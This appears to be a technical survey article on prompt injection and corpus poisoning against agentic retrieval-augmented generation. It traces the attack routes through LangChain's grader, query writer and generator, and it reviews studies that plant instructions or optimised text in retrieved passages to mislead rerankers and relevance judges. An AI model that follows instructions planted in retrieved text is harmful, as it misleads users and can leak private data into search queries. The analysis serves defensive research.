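# Prompt Injection in Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation

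## How a retrieval agent works and what prompt injection is

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software fetches passages from a document collection and gives them to a language model along with the user's question. The collection, or corpus, may be a company's internal files or the open web. The model can then answer using information that is private or that appeared after its training. In agentic RAG, the model also runs the search. It decides when to look something up, evaluates the results, and may search again with a new query before answering.

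Prompt injection is an attack in which someone writes text that a language model follows as if its user or developer had written it. An attacker can put such text in a document and wait for a system to retrieve it, without needing access to the system itself. An agent reads retrieved text at several points before it answers, so planted text can affect which passages it keeps, what it searches for next, and what it answers.

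### Plain RAG

Much of the work in plain RAG happens before anyone asks a question. A tutorial from LangChain, a company that makes open-source libraries for building applications on language models, demonstrates the process on a single blog post of 43,131 characters. A splitter cuts the post into 66 passages of up to 1,000 characters, with neighbouring passages overlapping by 200 characters. An embedding model then converts each passage into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and a database stores the results.

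When a question arrives, a retriever scores the stored passages against it. Some retrievers count shared words, usually giving rare words more weight. Others compare embeddings, which lets them find a passage that makes the right point in different vocabulary. In the usual form, which *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* (2025) sets out, one encoder $E_q$ turns the query $q$ into a vector, another encoder $E_p$ does the same for each passage $p$, and the score is the dot product of the two:

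$$\mathrm{sim}(q,p) = E_q(q)^\top E_p(p)$$

The retriever returns the $k$ passages with the highest scores, the "top $k$". LangChain's example uses $k = 2$. Larger systems often fetch more and pass them to a reranker, a model that reorders the passages so that the system can keep only the best few. These scores measure how well a passage matches the query, not whether it is true.

In the last step, the system puts the top passages in the prompt alongside the developer's instructions and the user's question, and a model call, the generator, writes the answer. The whole process uses one search and one model call.

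### An agentic pipeline, step by step

LangChain's *Build a custom RAG agent with LangGraph* adds a decision about whether to search, a grader and a rewriter to this design. The corpus is three posts from AI researcher Lilian Weng's blog. The agent keeps a running list of messages, starting with the user's question. A run goes as follows.

1. The model reads the message list and either replies to the user directly or calls the search tool with a query in its own words. "Hello!" gets a reply. A question about Weng's views on types of reward hacking leads to the query "types of reward hacking".
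2. The retriever fetches the closest passages, joins them into one block of text and adds the block to the message list.
3. The grader, a separate model call, reads the user's original question and the block, and returns "yes" if the block is relevant or "no" if it is not.
4. After a "yes", the generator reads the original question and the same block, and writes an answer of at most three sentences.
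5. After a "no", the rewriter reads the original question, without the passages, and produces an improved version. The new wording joins the message list and the run goes back to step 1.

According to LangChain, the loop lets the agent recover from a weak first search instead of stopping or making up an answer.

The grader gives one verdict on the whole block, so a single on-topic passage can be enough for the entire block to reach the generator. If the verdict is "no", the block does not go to the generator but stays in the message list, which the model in step 1 reads in full when it chooses the next query. The tutorial's code sets no limit on the number of search rounds, each of which consists of querying, retrieving and judging.

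The grader's prompt defines relevance loosely, so a document passes if it contains "keyword(s) or semantic meaning related to the user question". The grader is asked to check the document's topic, but not who wrote it, whether other sources agree with it or whether it is true. A confident falsehood about the right subject therefore passes as easily as an accurate passage. The version that LangChain had online in August 2025 used the same criterion. LangChain has since added a line telling the grader to treat the document as data only and ignore any instructions inside it, and a similar line for the generator. These lines address embedded commands but do not change the relevance criterion.

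### Origins of the design, and current agents

The grading, self-criticism and loop in this pipeline come from separate papers. *Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Yan, Gu et al., 2024) trained a small model to score each retrieved document against the question. If at least one document scores above an upper threshold, the system keeps the retrieved documents and trims them to their most relevant fragments. If every document scores below a lower threshold, it discards them all, has ChatGPT rewrite the question as search keywords and searches the web. Otherwise, it uses both the trimmed documents and web results. *Self-RAG* (Asai, Wu et al., 2023) trained a model to critique its own work by emitting special markers as it writes. These record whether to retrieve, whether a passage is relevant, whether it supports the sentence the model has just produced, and how useful the response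 is on a scale of 1 to 5. No marker checks whether the passage itself is reliable. The loop appeared earlier, in *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao et al., 2022), which prompted a model to alternate between written reasoning, an action such as a Wikipedia search, and the result of that action until it was ready to answer.

Yan and colleagues describe their evaluator as judging both relevance and reliability, but they trained it on labels that covered only relevance. For a typical question, a good document was one from the Wikipedia page about the question's subject. Their system considers source quality elsewhere, by preferring sites like Wikipedia when it searches the web. Yalavarthi (2026), in *Open-Source Reproduction and Explainability Analysis of Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation*, examined the trained evaluator by assigning each word a share of its score. The scores depended mostly on matching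 names. For a question about Henry Feilden's occupation, the word "Henry" raised the score of Feilden's Wikipedia article and lowered the score of a passage about mitochondria. A correct passage about who directed *Titanic* scored low, probably because film titles were rare in the training data. On 40 questions about people's religion, the evaluator most often accepted the retrieved documents, yet the system answered only 5% correctly. These results are what one would expect of a component trained to match subjects, though the word-level analysis covers just nine cases and one small model, and a prompted grader like LangChain's may well behave differently.

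Many current search agents have no separate grader or rewriter at all. Mishra, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of agentic RAG, describe an agent as a policy $\pi_\theta$ that picks its next action $a_t$ on the basis of a working memory $\mathcal{M}_t$:

$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid \mathcal{M}_t)$$

The action may be a search, a step of reasoning, a call to some other tool, or stopping to answer. Search results go into the memory, so each later choice can depend on everything retrieved so far. Deep-research agents, which run many searches to produce a long cited report, may also split up the reading. In a newer tutorial from LangChain, a main agent searches, subagents each read a retrieved passage and send back a summary, and the main agent writes the answer from those summaries. These systems still judge relevance, but they do so within the model's reasoning or by choosing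 what to summarise, so there may be no yes-or-no output for a tester to inspect.

### One question through two search rounds

Yao and colleagues include a question that shows why an agent might need to search more than once: what is the elevation range of the area into which the eastern sector of the Colorado orogeny extends? (An orogeny is an episode of mountain building.) The answer depends on two facts, each on a different page, and the agent needs the first to look up the second.

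In the first round, the agent searches for the Colorado orogeny and finds a passage explaining that its eastern sector extends into the High Plains. The passage is on topic but gives no elevation. In the second round, the agent searches for the High Plains of the United States and finds that they rise from around 1,800 to 7,000 feet from east to west. It answers "1,800 to 7,000 ft" and stops. In the original example, the agent also has to look further down the orogeny page for "eastern sector", and it has to narrow its search for "High Plains" after getting a page that lists two regions of that name.

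LangChain's pipeline would probably fail here. The first passage shares keywords with the question, so the grader should return "yes" and send it to the generator, which would then have to respond that it cannot determine the elevation. To reach the second round, the pipeline needs either a stricter grader that checks whether the passages are enough to answer the question, or a model that can search again after reading them, as in ReAct.

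The agent took the words "High Plains", which do not appear in the question, from the first passage and used them as its second query. Search agents are supposed to work this way, so whoever writes the first passage can influence the second search.

### Indirect prompt injection

The name "prompt injection" dates from 2022, when users of applications built on GPT-3 found that they could type instructions that overrode the developer's. In these attacks, the attacker is the user. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker outside the conversation places instructions in data that an application is likely to retrieve. They demonstrated it on the GPT-4 version of Bing Chat, code-completion tools and their own test applications. The passive delivery routes they listed include a web page pushed up the rankings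 with search-engine optimisation, a comment in a public code repository and a tampered file in a document collection. The active routes include an email that an automated assistant will process. In informal tests, they also noticed that a model might run follow-up searches for evidence to support the injected text.

Greshake and colleagues argued that retrieval "blurs the line between data and instructions". The developer's rules, the user's question and the retrieved passages all reach the model as text in the same context window. A developer can put markers around the passages and ask the model to treat them as data, but this works only if the model follows that request. LangChain recommends both measures in its tutorial but adds that "No mitigation is foolproof", because current models take in instructions and data together.

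### Corpus poisoning, and how a false claim differs from an instruction

Corpus poisoning means adding or editing documents so that a retrieval system gives an answer the attacker chose. *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages* (2023) used the term in its original, narrower sense, for passages designed to appear among the top results, regardless of what a reader did with them. *PoisonedRAG* (2024) extended the attack to control the answer as well. The attacker picks a question and a wrong answer, then plants texts that the retriever will return and that lead the generator to that answer. The planted text may contain false claims, instructions or both, so corpus poisoning and indirect prompt injection overlap.

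The High Plains question shows the difference between a planted false claim and a planted instruction. Suppose an attacker wants the agent to give the upper limit as 9,000 feet. To plant a false claim, the attacker could publish an ordinary-looking page about the region that gives 9,000 feet as its highest elevation. An agent that repeats this figure is reporting what a source contains, as RAG systems are meant to do, but it has trusted a source it shouldn't have. To plant an instruction, the attacker could take an accurate page and add a sentence telling AI systems to answer 9,000 feet regardless of what they read elsewhere. A model that obeys is taking instructions from a document, when only the user and the developer should give them.

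A lot of text falls between a claim and an instruction. A page might report that a new survey has replaced all earlier elevation figures and that other websites are out of date. This is a claim, but a model that accepts it will throw out the accurate passages just as if someone had ordered it to. Similarly, a model that accepts that only one particular document can settle the question will search for that document next. This confusion can also happen without an attacker. The blog post in LangChain's plain RAG tutorial includes the output format that another program, Auto-GPT, used for its replies. LangChain warns that a model which retrieves this passage may start answering in that format, although the post only describes it.

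The distinction matters in practice because a filter that looks for commands will miss a document that contains only false claims, and a model that never follows instructions in documents can still base its answers on those claims.

### Attack success rate

Researchers usually report results as an attack success rate (ASR), the share of test cases in which the attacker's stated goal is reached. That goal varies from study to study. *PoisonedRAG* counts a case as a success when the system gives the attacker's chosen answer, which happened for 97% of target questions on one dataset with five planted texts per question. For the 2023 corpus-poisoning attack, success meant getting a planted passage into the top results. Its success rates were above 50% even for the retrievers that were harder to attack, but they measure only retrieval, and a passage can reach the top results without changing the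 answer.

Two studies with the same goal can still measure different parts of a system. If a system searches once, and a planted passage has an effect only when the system retrieves and keeps it, then

$$\text{ASR} = P(\text{retrieved}) \times P(\text{kept} \mid \text{retrieved}) \times P(\text{goal reached} \mid \text{kept})$$

Suppose the retriever returns the planted passage for 50% of questions, the grader keeps it in 80% of those cases, and the generator gives the attacker's answer in half of the cases where the passage reaches it. An end-to-end test, in which the passage has to get through every step, would measure an ASR of 20%. For the same system and attack, a frozen-context test, which skips retrieval and puts the passage straight into the model's input, would measure 50%.

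The ASR also depends on the number of tries. An attack that works 10% of the time will succeed at least once in ten independent attempts about 65% of the time, and a paper could report either figure as the ASR. Studies also differ in how many documents the attacker may plant, in whether a person, a string match or another model judges success, and in what the attacker knows. A black-box attacker sees only the system's public behaviour, while a white-box attacker also knows its model weights or internal prompts. Comparisons are safest within a single study, where the researchers changed one thing and held the rest fixed.

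## What the grading and rewriting steps expose

A planted passage can affect a retrieval agent only through the model calls that read it. One way to look for weak points is therefore to list, for each call, the outside text it reads and what its output controls. This shows which routes an attacker could try, but not how often an attack would work, because that depends on how a particular model responds to a particular text.

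The table below traces the current code of LangChain's tutorial pipeline, assuming the user is honest and an attacker has written some of the documents. "Query writer" means the call in step 1, which either searches or replies to the user.

| Model call | Untrusted text it reads | What its output controls | What an attacker could gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query writer | None in the first round; after that, every block of passages retrieved so far, including rejected ones | Whether to search again, the words of the query, or a direct reply to the user | A search for a page the attacker has prepared, private text in a query, or an answer based on rejected passages |
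| Grader | The newest block of passages | Whether the run goes to the generator or the rewriter | A planted passage reaches the generator, or honest passages miss it and the agent searches again |
| Rewriter | None; it reads only the user's question | A new wording of the question | Nothing directly, though the attacker may be able to make it run |
| Generator | The newest block of passages | The final answer | A false answer, a refusal to answer, or other text the attacker wants the user to read |

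The query writer is the most exposed of the four. It receives only the message list, without the warning about embedded instructions that LangChain gives the grader and the generator. After the grader answers "no", the query writer can reply to the user instead of searching again, and a reply ends the run. A passage that the grader rejected could therefore still shape the answer without reaching the generator. A capable model would probably search again, but the code doesn't require it to.

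### Getting passages accepted or rejected

A planted passage may need little effort to get past the grader, since a page on the right subject will usually pass. In LangChain's pipeline, a planted passage can even pass because of a legitimate passage in the same block. Attackers therefore often don't need to add instructions for the grader.

Getting honest passages rejected can be just as useful to an attacker. If a planted passage leads LangChain's grader to return "no", the generator receives nothing from the block, including its honest passages, and the agent searches again. This is harder when a grader scores each passage separately, as in corrective RAG, because the text of one passage cannot change the score of another. The attacker would instead have to crowd the honest passages out of the top $k$ with text the retriever ranks highly.

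A rejection matters most when it sends the system to a less protected source. Corrective RAG searches the web when its own documents score badly, so an attacker who can't change a company's files may still reach the system by publishing a web page. Yalavarthi lists the original system's upper threshold for one set of questions as 0.59 on a scale from −1 to 1. The system uses web results unless a document scores above that threshold, which is about four fifths of the way up the scale. The attacker doesn't have to trigger the search, because gaps in the collection can do so, as can grading mistakes like the low score for a correct passage about *Titanic*.

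### Why free text is riskier than a yes or no

The format of a model's output limits what an attacker can do with it. Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, propose a design in which a quarantined model reads the untrusted text and passes on only numbers, true/false values or choices from a list the developer fixed in advance. These values can't contain instructions. A separate model, which never reads the untrusted text, uses these values to decide what to do.

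LangChain's grader is similarly limited. Its output field can hold any string, but the code only checks whether the string is "yes" and then discards it. An attacker who controls this output can therefore only choose between two steps that the developer wrote. A search query, by contrast, can contain a name the attacker invented, a figure from a private file, or an instruction to whichever model reads it next. If a developer asked the grader to explain its verdict and passed the explanation to the rewriter, an attacker could send free text through the grader too.

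The bottleneck gives only limited protection, though. Jacob and colleagues' design stops the untrusted text at the quarantined model, but in LangChain's pipeline a "yes" sends the full passages on to the generator. A one-word verdict can also be wrong. Jacob and colleagues' guarantee covers planted instructions but not misleading data, which they exclude from the attacks they set out to prevent.

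### Why it matters what the rewriter reads

Jacob and colleagues give the example of a shopping agent that writes its first search query from the customer's request alone. They assume the customer is honest, so this step carries no risk of injection. The risk begins when the agent reads product reviews. An attacker may be able to make LangChain's rewriter run but, as with the shopping agent's first query, can't influence what it writes.

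This protection ends at the next call, when the query writer reads the new question alongside the rejected passages. A developer could prevent this by deleting those passages from the message list. Letting the rewriter read passages would be worse, because the code labels the rewriter's output as a user message, so text influenced by an attacker would carry the user's authority.

Hiding all retrieved text from the query writer would rule out multi-step searches like the one about the Colorado orogeny. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Security of Deep Research Agents*, see the same problem with defences that fix an agent's plan before it reads anything untrusted. Such defences can protect actions like sending the finished report, but not the direction of the research, which has to change with what the agent reads.

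### What an attacker can do with the next query

An attacker can use this dependence to steer the agent to a search in which legitimate pages won't rank first. Suppose a planted page says that the eastern sector of the Colorado orogeny extends into a region with an invented name. An agent that believes this will search for the name, and the only page about it will be a second one the attacker wrote. The legitimate page about the High Plains may never be retrieved. The attacker's second page doesn't have to resemble the user's question, since the retriever compares it with the new query. In *KidnapRAG* (2026), Luo and colleagues test an attack of this kind, in which some documents match the first search, others redirect the next query, and others supply the false evidence.

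A query can also leak private information. An agent that searches both a company's files and the web might read an internal document and then put a project name or a sales figure into a web query, either because planted text encouraged this or because the detail made the query more precise. The search provider and anyone who monitors the agent's queries can then read it. A website's owner would normally learn something only if the agent also opened a page there, for example at an address that contained the private text. LangChain's example searches only three blog posts, so this risk arises when a developer connects the same design to private files and an outside search service.

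### Using up the search budget

Each rejected round in LangChain's pipeline takes three model calls: one to write the query, one to grade the results and one to rewrite the question. The input to the query-writing call also grows by one rejected block each round, so over ten rounds it includes a total of 0 + 1 + ... + 9 = 45 blocks of old results. Only the developer or the library's defaults can cap the number of rounds. With a cap of three, an attacker who wastes all three rounds may leave the agent with nothing to base an answer on.

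Attackers can also drive up costs without prolonging the search. *Inference Cost Attacks for Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) studies planted documents that make a model use far more tokens, the units of text by which providers usually charge. One such document can affect many users, because their ordinary questions retrieve it. In *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026), the attacker supplies a tampered retriever that can prolong an agent's search without any change to the documents. Luo and colleagues point out that extra searching is hard to recognise as an attack, because research agents are meant to look into subjects more deeply.

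Some experimental evidence supports taking this seriously. In *Agent-Fence*, Puppala, Hossain and colleagues tested 14 classes of attack on eight agent designs, all running the same model. Attacks that run up costs had the highest average rate of security failures, at 62%, and turning off retries in two of the agents lowered it. The exact figures need some caution. The paper marks all eight designs as exposed to direct prompt injection, which by its own rule means a failure rate of at least 30% in the standard set-up, but it also reports rates below 20% for prompt-based attacks in that set-up.

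### A simple model of success

The product behind an end-to-end attack success rate also gives the chance that an attack succeeds in a single round. Suppose an attacker wants the generator to follow an instruction in a planted passage. With invented values for the chances that the retriever returns the passage, that the grader then keeps it and that the generator then obeys it, the result might be 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.24. If an agent went through three such rounds, and each was independent of the others, the chance of at least one success would be

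$$1 - (1 - 0.24)^3 = 1 - 0.76^3 \approx 0.56$$

Real rounds are not independent, so the true figure could be lower or higher. A reworded question often retrieves much the same passages, and the same model reads them. If the model ignored an instruction the first time, it will probably ignore it again, especially since LangChain's tutorial sets the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero. If every round repeated the first, the total would stay at 0.24. LangChain's pipeline also stops searching at the first "yes", so planted text gets at most one chance to influence the generator. With these numbers, the total for that route could not exceed 0.5, the chance that the generator follows the instruction.

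In other agents, an early round can make a later one more dangerous. Suppose a failed first round always leaves the agent with a query that is certain to retrieve the attacker's next page. In each later round, the chance of retrieval then rises from 0.6 to 1, and the chance of success rises from 0.24 to 0.4. The chance of at least one success in three rounds would be 1 − 0.76 × 0.6² ≈ 0.73. Repeated searches can help the attacker even without this steering. *Socrates-RAG* (2026) points out that repeating a poisoned question can bring back more copies of the same planted claim, which an agent could mistake for agreement between sources.

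The three factors can also affect one another within a round. In *Poisoned Playbooks* (2026), a study of AI agents that do security work, when an attack failed, the agent had often retrieved the poisoned document but rejected its claim. Contrary evidence in source code could lead an agent to reject the claim. A planted passage is therefore likely to work better if the grader has removed the honest passages that contradict it.

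An attacker who instead wants to redirect the next query in LangChain's pipeline needs the planted passage to be in a block that the grader rejects, because a "yes" ends the search. With the same invented numbers, this happens in at most 0.6 × 0.2 = 12% of rounds, and the query writer may still ignore the passage.

### How a filter can concentrate planted text

A grader that judges passages one at a time can increase the proportion of planted text in what the generator reads. Suppose the retriever returns ten passages, one of them planted, and the grader keeps the planted passage 90% of the time and each honest passage 40% of the time. On average, it keeps 0.9 planted passages and 9 × 0.4 = 3.6 honest ones. Planted passages therefore rise from 10% of those retrieved to 0.9 / 4.5 = 20% of the expected number kept.

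A gap like this is plausible because the attacker can write a passage around one question, while many honest passages will match it only loosely. The grader multiplies the ratio of planted to honest passages by the ratio of their chances of being kept, here 0.9 / 0.4 = 2.25. A reranker with the same bias, placed before the grader, would multiply that ratio by 2.25 again and bring the planted share to 36%. A grader that kept planted passages less often than honest ones would reduce the planted share.

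### Who can write to the corpus and who can see the queries

Luo and colleagues sort attackers by what they can do. The most studied type, included in 23 of the 34 studies they review, can only publish new web pages. Only three studies consider attackers who can edit pages that agents already retrieve often, such as forum threads and wiki entries, and so exploit those pages' ranking and reputation. Two consider attackers who can insert entries into the search results, for instance through adverts or a compromised search service.

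With a private corpus, the possible attackers are mainly employees and anyone whose emails, support tickets or uploads the company indexes. In *A Security Meta-Model for Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, Nouyep, Salva and Puys (2026) treat poisoning as less likely but still possible when the corpus is internal-only. Falling back to web search undoes part of this benefit, because the system then reads public pages for the questions its own files answer worst.

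Knowing the query helps an attacker because the planted page has to match it. Luo and colleagues argue that attackers usually don't know what a user will ask, and that the agent will rewrite the question anyway. But according to *KidnapRAG*, several real services display parts of their agents' reasoning, including the queries they generate. Even in a black-box attack, an attacker could submit a likely question, read the queries and write pages to match them, although the agent may search differently for someone else.

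*A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates attacks on questions or records the attacker knows in advance from attacks with a broader target, such as any future question about a topic. The broader kind accounts for 31 of the 64 attack papers it reviews but only 2 of the 56 defence papers.

### Published taxonomies

Several surveys classify the threats to RAG systems and agents, but most have no separate category for the grader or the rewriter. Xu and colleagues sort their 64 attack papers into poisoning before retrieval (42 papers), manipulation of retrieval (5), exploitation of retrieved text (1) and extraction of private knowledge (16). They classify each paper by the first point where the attack acts, so a document planted to mislead a grader would count as poisoning. This rule partly explains the small numbers for later steps.

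Nouyep and colleagues include agentic orchestration among their eight attack surfaces, but none of the 38 attacks in their catalogue belongs to it. When a developer marks a system as agentic in the group's risk-assessment tool, the tool adds that surface but no further risks. This is partly because their main literature search ended in February 2026, before *KidnapRAG* and several other papers on searching agents appeared.

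Luo and colleagues' taxonomy contains the closest match to the problems in this section. It divides 19 classes of attack among retrieval, planning, evidence integration and report writing, and places a separate trust boundary at the point where text an agent has already read determines its next query. Only 9 of the 34 studies they reviewed involve the planning stage.

Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, sorts attacks into seven layers, including memory, tools and reasoning. One planted passage could fall under all three if it poisons a retrieval corpus, arrives through a search tool and changes the agent's plan. Chu also argues that a defence at one layer cannot detect an attack at another, which assumes that the defence never examines the material carrying the attack. This assumption doesn't hold well for a retrieval agent, because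 the grader, query writer and generator can all read the same passage. A guard classifier placed directly after the retriever would therefore examine text aimed at any of them.

*Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), another survey, focuses on consequences. Poisoned text usually leads an ordinary RAG system to give a bad answer, but an agent with other tools may act on the text.

Mishra and colleagues make the broadest claim about agentic RAG, that every retrieval step adds risk because it is another opportunity to encounter injected content. They argue for this but don't measure it. The result they cite alongside it, a 90% success rate with five planted documents, is for RAG in general and doesn't compare different numbers of retrieval rounds. The claim is sound for exposure, since more searches can't lower the chance of having read at least one planted passage.

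Extra searches can make the final answer more or less likely to be wrong. Luo and colleagues describe how further searches can dilute a single planted page with legitimate evidence, but can also amplify the page's influence once it has changed the agent's plan. *KidnapRAG* similarly reports that repeated reasoning and searching makes agents more robust to simple poisoning but gives attackers a sequence of steps to exploit. An extra search is therefore most likely to help the attacker when planted text has already influenced the query.

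## Experiments on the grading step alone

The simplest way to test how planted text affects a grader or reranker is to leave out the search. Researchers give a model a question and some passages, add text to one passage, and see whether the model's grade or ranking changes. Most of these frozen-context tests come from information retrieval, where language models rank search results and label them for relevance. Their results apply more directly to rerankers than to graders that answer yes or no.

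### Four ways to judge passages

In pointwise judging, the model reads one passage at a time and gives it a score or label. Corrective RAG's evaluator works this way. LangChain's grader does too, but it treats a whole block of passages as one document. In pairwise judging, the model reads two passages and picks the more relevant one. This can take many calls, since 100 passages form 4,950 pairs. In listwise judging, the model reads several passages and returns them in order of relevance. In setwise judging, the model reads several passages and picks the most relevant one, and a sorting algorithm repeats this step to build a ranking.

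Planted text can do more in the last three formats than in pointwise judging. The model reads it alongside competing passages, so the text can include an instruction to choose one passage over the rest.

### Instructions aimed at rerankers

Qian, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *The Ranking Blind Spot*, tested two kinds of planted instruction. The first replaces the task of judging relevance with that of naming whichever passage contains a certain marker. The second keeps the ranking task but redefines relevance so that the passage with the marker counts as the most relevant, whatever else it contains. Only the first requires the attacker to know what form of answer the ranker expects.

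The questions and passages came from the 2019 and 2020 Deep Learning tracks of TREC, a series of search evaluations in which human assessors grade passages from 0 to 3. The researchers ran up to 4,096 cases per condition. They first ran each case without an attack, then added the instruction to a passage the model had not picked. The attack succeeded if the model now picked that passage or, in listwise judging, ranked it first.

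*The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) repeats the experiment and extends it to more models and datasets. The table shows success rates on the 2019 questions, with the original figure first and the replication's second. Most of the model names include the model's size in billions of parameters.

| Model | Task replaced, pairwise | Relevance redefined, pairwise | Relevance redefined, listwise |
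|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100% / 100% | 3% / 3% | 29% / 18% |
| Qwen3-8B | 91% / 96% | 27% / 8% | 29% / 38% |
| Qwen3-14B | 85% / 90% | 98% / 98% | 93% / 97% |
| Qwen3-32B | 99% / 96% | 95% / 95% | 98% / 97% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 99% / 96% | 92% / 92% | 96% / 92% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 100% / 99% | 71% / 71% | 98% / 99% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 98% / 99% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |

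Qian and colleagues concluded that more capable models are more vulnerable. Their results support this mainly for attacks that redefine relevance, which rarely worked on the smallest models in the table and almost always worked on the most capable. Attacks that replace the task worked on nearly all the models. A likely reason is that even a small model can find a marker, while applying a new definition of relevance takes more skill.

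A smaller test by the same group suggests the opposite. They took Google's top ten pages for each of ten queries and added an instruction to the end of the page that the model had ranked last. The page rose by an average of 2.1 to 4.7 places with Llama-3-8B, depending on the wording of the ranking prompt, but only 0.8 to 2.3 with Llama-3-70B. Neither model came close to always ranking the page first. Whole web pages are much longer than TREC passages, which average under 60 words, so the instruction made up less of what the model read.

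### What the replication confirmed and qualified

The replication's pairwise and setwise success rates differed from the originals by less than six percentage points on average. In listwise judging, Yin and colleagues found an error in the original task-replacing prompt that caused invalid outputs. They corrected the error after consulting the original team, but left listwise judging with the task-replacing prompt out of their later analyses. The original rates for that combination, which range from 16% to 95%, are therefore unreliable.

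Larger models were generally, but not consistently, more vulnerable in the replication too. In pairwise judging, the attack that redefines relevance worked 75% of the time on Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model in its family, but 3% of the time on the next size up.

The placement of the injected text affects its success, although Qian and colleagues described the weakness as independent of position. In their own results, moving the redefining text from the end of the passage to the start cut its pairwise success on Qwen3-32B from 95% to 59%. Yin and colleagues found almost the same drop. Such a drop was an exception among pairwise results, but in setwise judging, text at the end often had a success rate 10 to 20 points higher than text at the start.

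The biggest difference was between architectures. Most current language models are decoder-only, meaning they interpret each word using only what came before it. Flan-T5 is an encoder-decoder model, which reads the whole input in both directions before it writes anything. Attacks on the two tested sizes of Flan-T5 succeeded only about 3% of the time in pairwise and setwise judging. Under the same conditions, the average success rate was 56% for Qwen3-1.7B and 46% for Gemma-3-4B, which are decoder-only models similar in size to the larger Flan-T5. Yin and colleagues suggest that reading in both directions protects the model from instructions at the end of the prompt. They didn't test this explanation, and Flan-T5 also differs from the newer models in its training. Flan-T5 couldn't produce valid listwise rankings, with or without an attack. A mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of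 its parameters for each word, was about as vulnerable as an ordinary model of similar size.

The attacks also worked on four specialised collections, covering biomedicine, scientific claims, arguments and encyclopedia entries. They succeeded most often on the encyclopedia entries, which averaged 50 words, and less often on the arguments, which averaged 292. Length doesn't fully explain these differences, because the scientific passages were shorter than the arguments but harder to attack.

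### Damage to the ranking as a whole

A success rate counts every changed choice, even if the model has swapped one poor passage for another. To measure the effect on search quality, Yin and colleagues used normalised discounted cumulative gain over the first ten results, or nDCG@10. In its simplest form, it adds up the relevance grades $rel_i$ of those results, giving less weight to lower positions, and divides by the total for the best possible order:

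$$\mathrm{nDCG@10} = \frac{\mathrm{DCG@10}}{\text{best possible DCG@10}}, \qquad \mathrm{DCG@10} = \sum_{i=1}^{10} \frac{rel_i}{\log_2(i+1)}$$

A passage graded 3 adds 3 points in first place, 1.5 in third and 1 in seventh. A perfect ranking scores 1.

In this test, a keyword retriever found the candidates and a model reranked the top 100 by setwise judging. The researchers planted an instruction in every passage that the assessors had graded 0. The average nDCG@10 across models fell from 0.658 to 0.295. The keyword retriever scored 0.506 without reranking, so using an attacked reranker was usually worse than not reranking. Llama-3.3-70B's score fell from 0.729 to 0.074 in its worst condition, while Flan-T5's score barely fell.

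Few attackers could do this, because they would need to edit every irrelevant candidate. Yin and colleagues themselves call these conditions unrealistic. The measure is also of little use for assessing an attacker with one page. If ten equally relevant passages filled the top ten and an attacker's irrelevant page took first place, pushing the rest down, the score would fall only from 1 to 0.78, although the generator would now read the attacker's text first.

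### Text optimised by an algorithm

Plain instructions to a ranker are easy for a person to spot. Xing, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?*, used an algorithm to write less obvious text, adding 30 tokens to a product description one at a time. For each position, the algorithm uses the ranking model's gradients, which estimate how a different token would change the output, to shortlist 512 candidates. It then scores each candidate $x$ on two losses, where lower is better:

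$$\mathcal{L}(x) = w_{\text{tar}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{tar}}(x) + w_{\text{read}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{read}}(x)$$

The target loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{tar}}$ is low when the token makes the model likely to name the attacker's product first, and the readability loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{read}}$ is low when the token follows naturally from the preceding text. Readability gets more weight when the model assigns most of the probability to a few next tokens, so the algorithm tends to depart from natural wording only where many words would fit. It chooses randomly among the candidates, favouring those with low scores, and moves to the next position once the chosen token stops changing.

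On four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the target product's average rank was between 2.4 and 5.3, depending on the model and product category. Xing and colleagues put the expected rank without an attack at 5.5. They also tested two older optimisation methods that had originally been evaluated only with the target last in the input list. With the products in random order, one of these methods never beat 5.5.

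The algorithm needs the ranking model's weights, but Xing and colleagues report that the text it produces also works on other models. The text's advantage over the plain instructions is that it reads more naturally. There is no sign that it is more effective, though the two approaches have not been tested on the same models and data.

### Relevance judges

A relevance judge is a language model that labels single passages, usually so that researchers can evaluate a search engine without paying human assessors. It is the closest well-studied match to a yes-or-no grader. The studies below mostly use a four-point scale, from 0 for an irrelevant passage to 3 for one that is dedicated to the question and contains the exact answer. A 1 means the passage is related but doesn't answer the question, and a 2 means it has some answer, perhaps unclear or surrounded by extraneous material.

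*LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues, 2025) compared nine models with human assessors. If scores of 2 and 3 count as relevant, the assessors accepted 33% of the passages, GPT-4 with a basic prompt accepted 53%, and Cohere's Command-R+ accepted 84%. Even without an attacker, the stronger models were less reliable when they accepted a passage than when they rejected one. At least 82% of their rejections matched the human verdict, compared with only 39% to 69% of their acceptances.

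The researchers then inserted the question into passages that could not answer it. With the basic prompt, GPT-4 gave the top score to about 26% of passages made of random words. Inserting the question into real but irrelevant passages usually raised their score only to 1. Such passages would fail a grader that requires an answer, but might pass LangChain's, which accepts documents containing keywords related to the question.

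*Illusions of Relevance* (Tamber and Lin, 2025) used the same basic prompt and found almost no such effect on GPT-4o. Inserting the question into a random passage or a string of random words earned a perfect score at most 0.2% of the time. Alaofi and colleagues also found GPT-4o highly resistant, especially on random words, so much of the conflict between the two papers comes from comparing GPT-4 with GPT-4o. Alaofi and colleagues also took their irrelevant passages from search results for the same question, so these were already closer to the topic. When Tamber and Lin added the question to passages that GPT-4o had scored 2, it raised 46% of them to 3, so adding query words can help a passage that is nearly good enough even when it does almost nothing for one on another subject.

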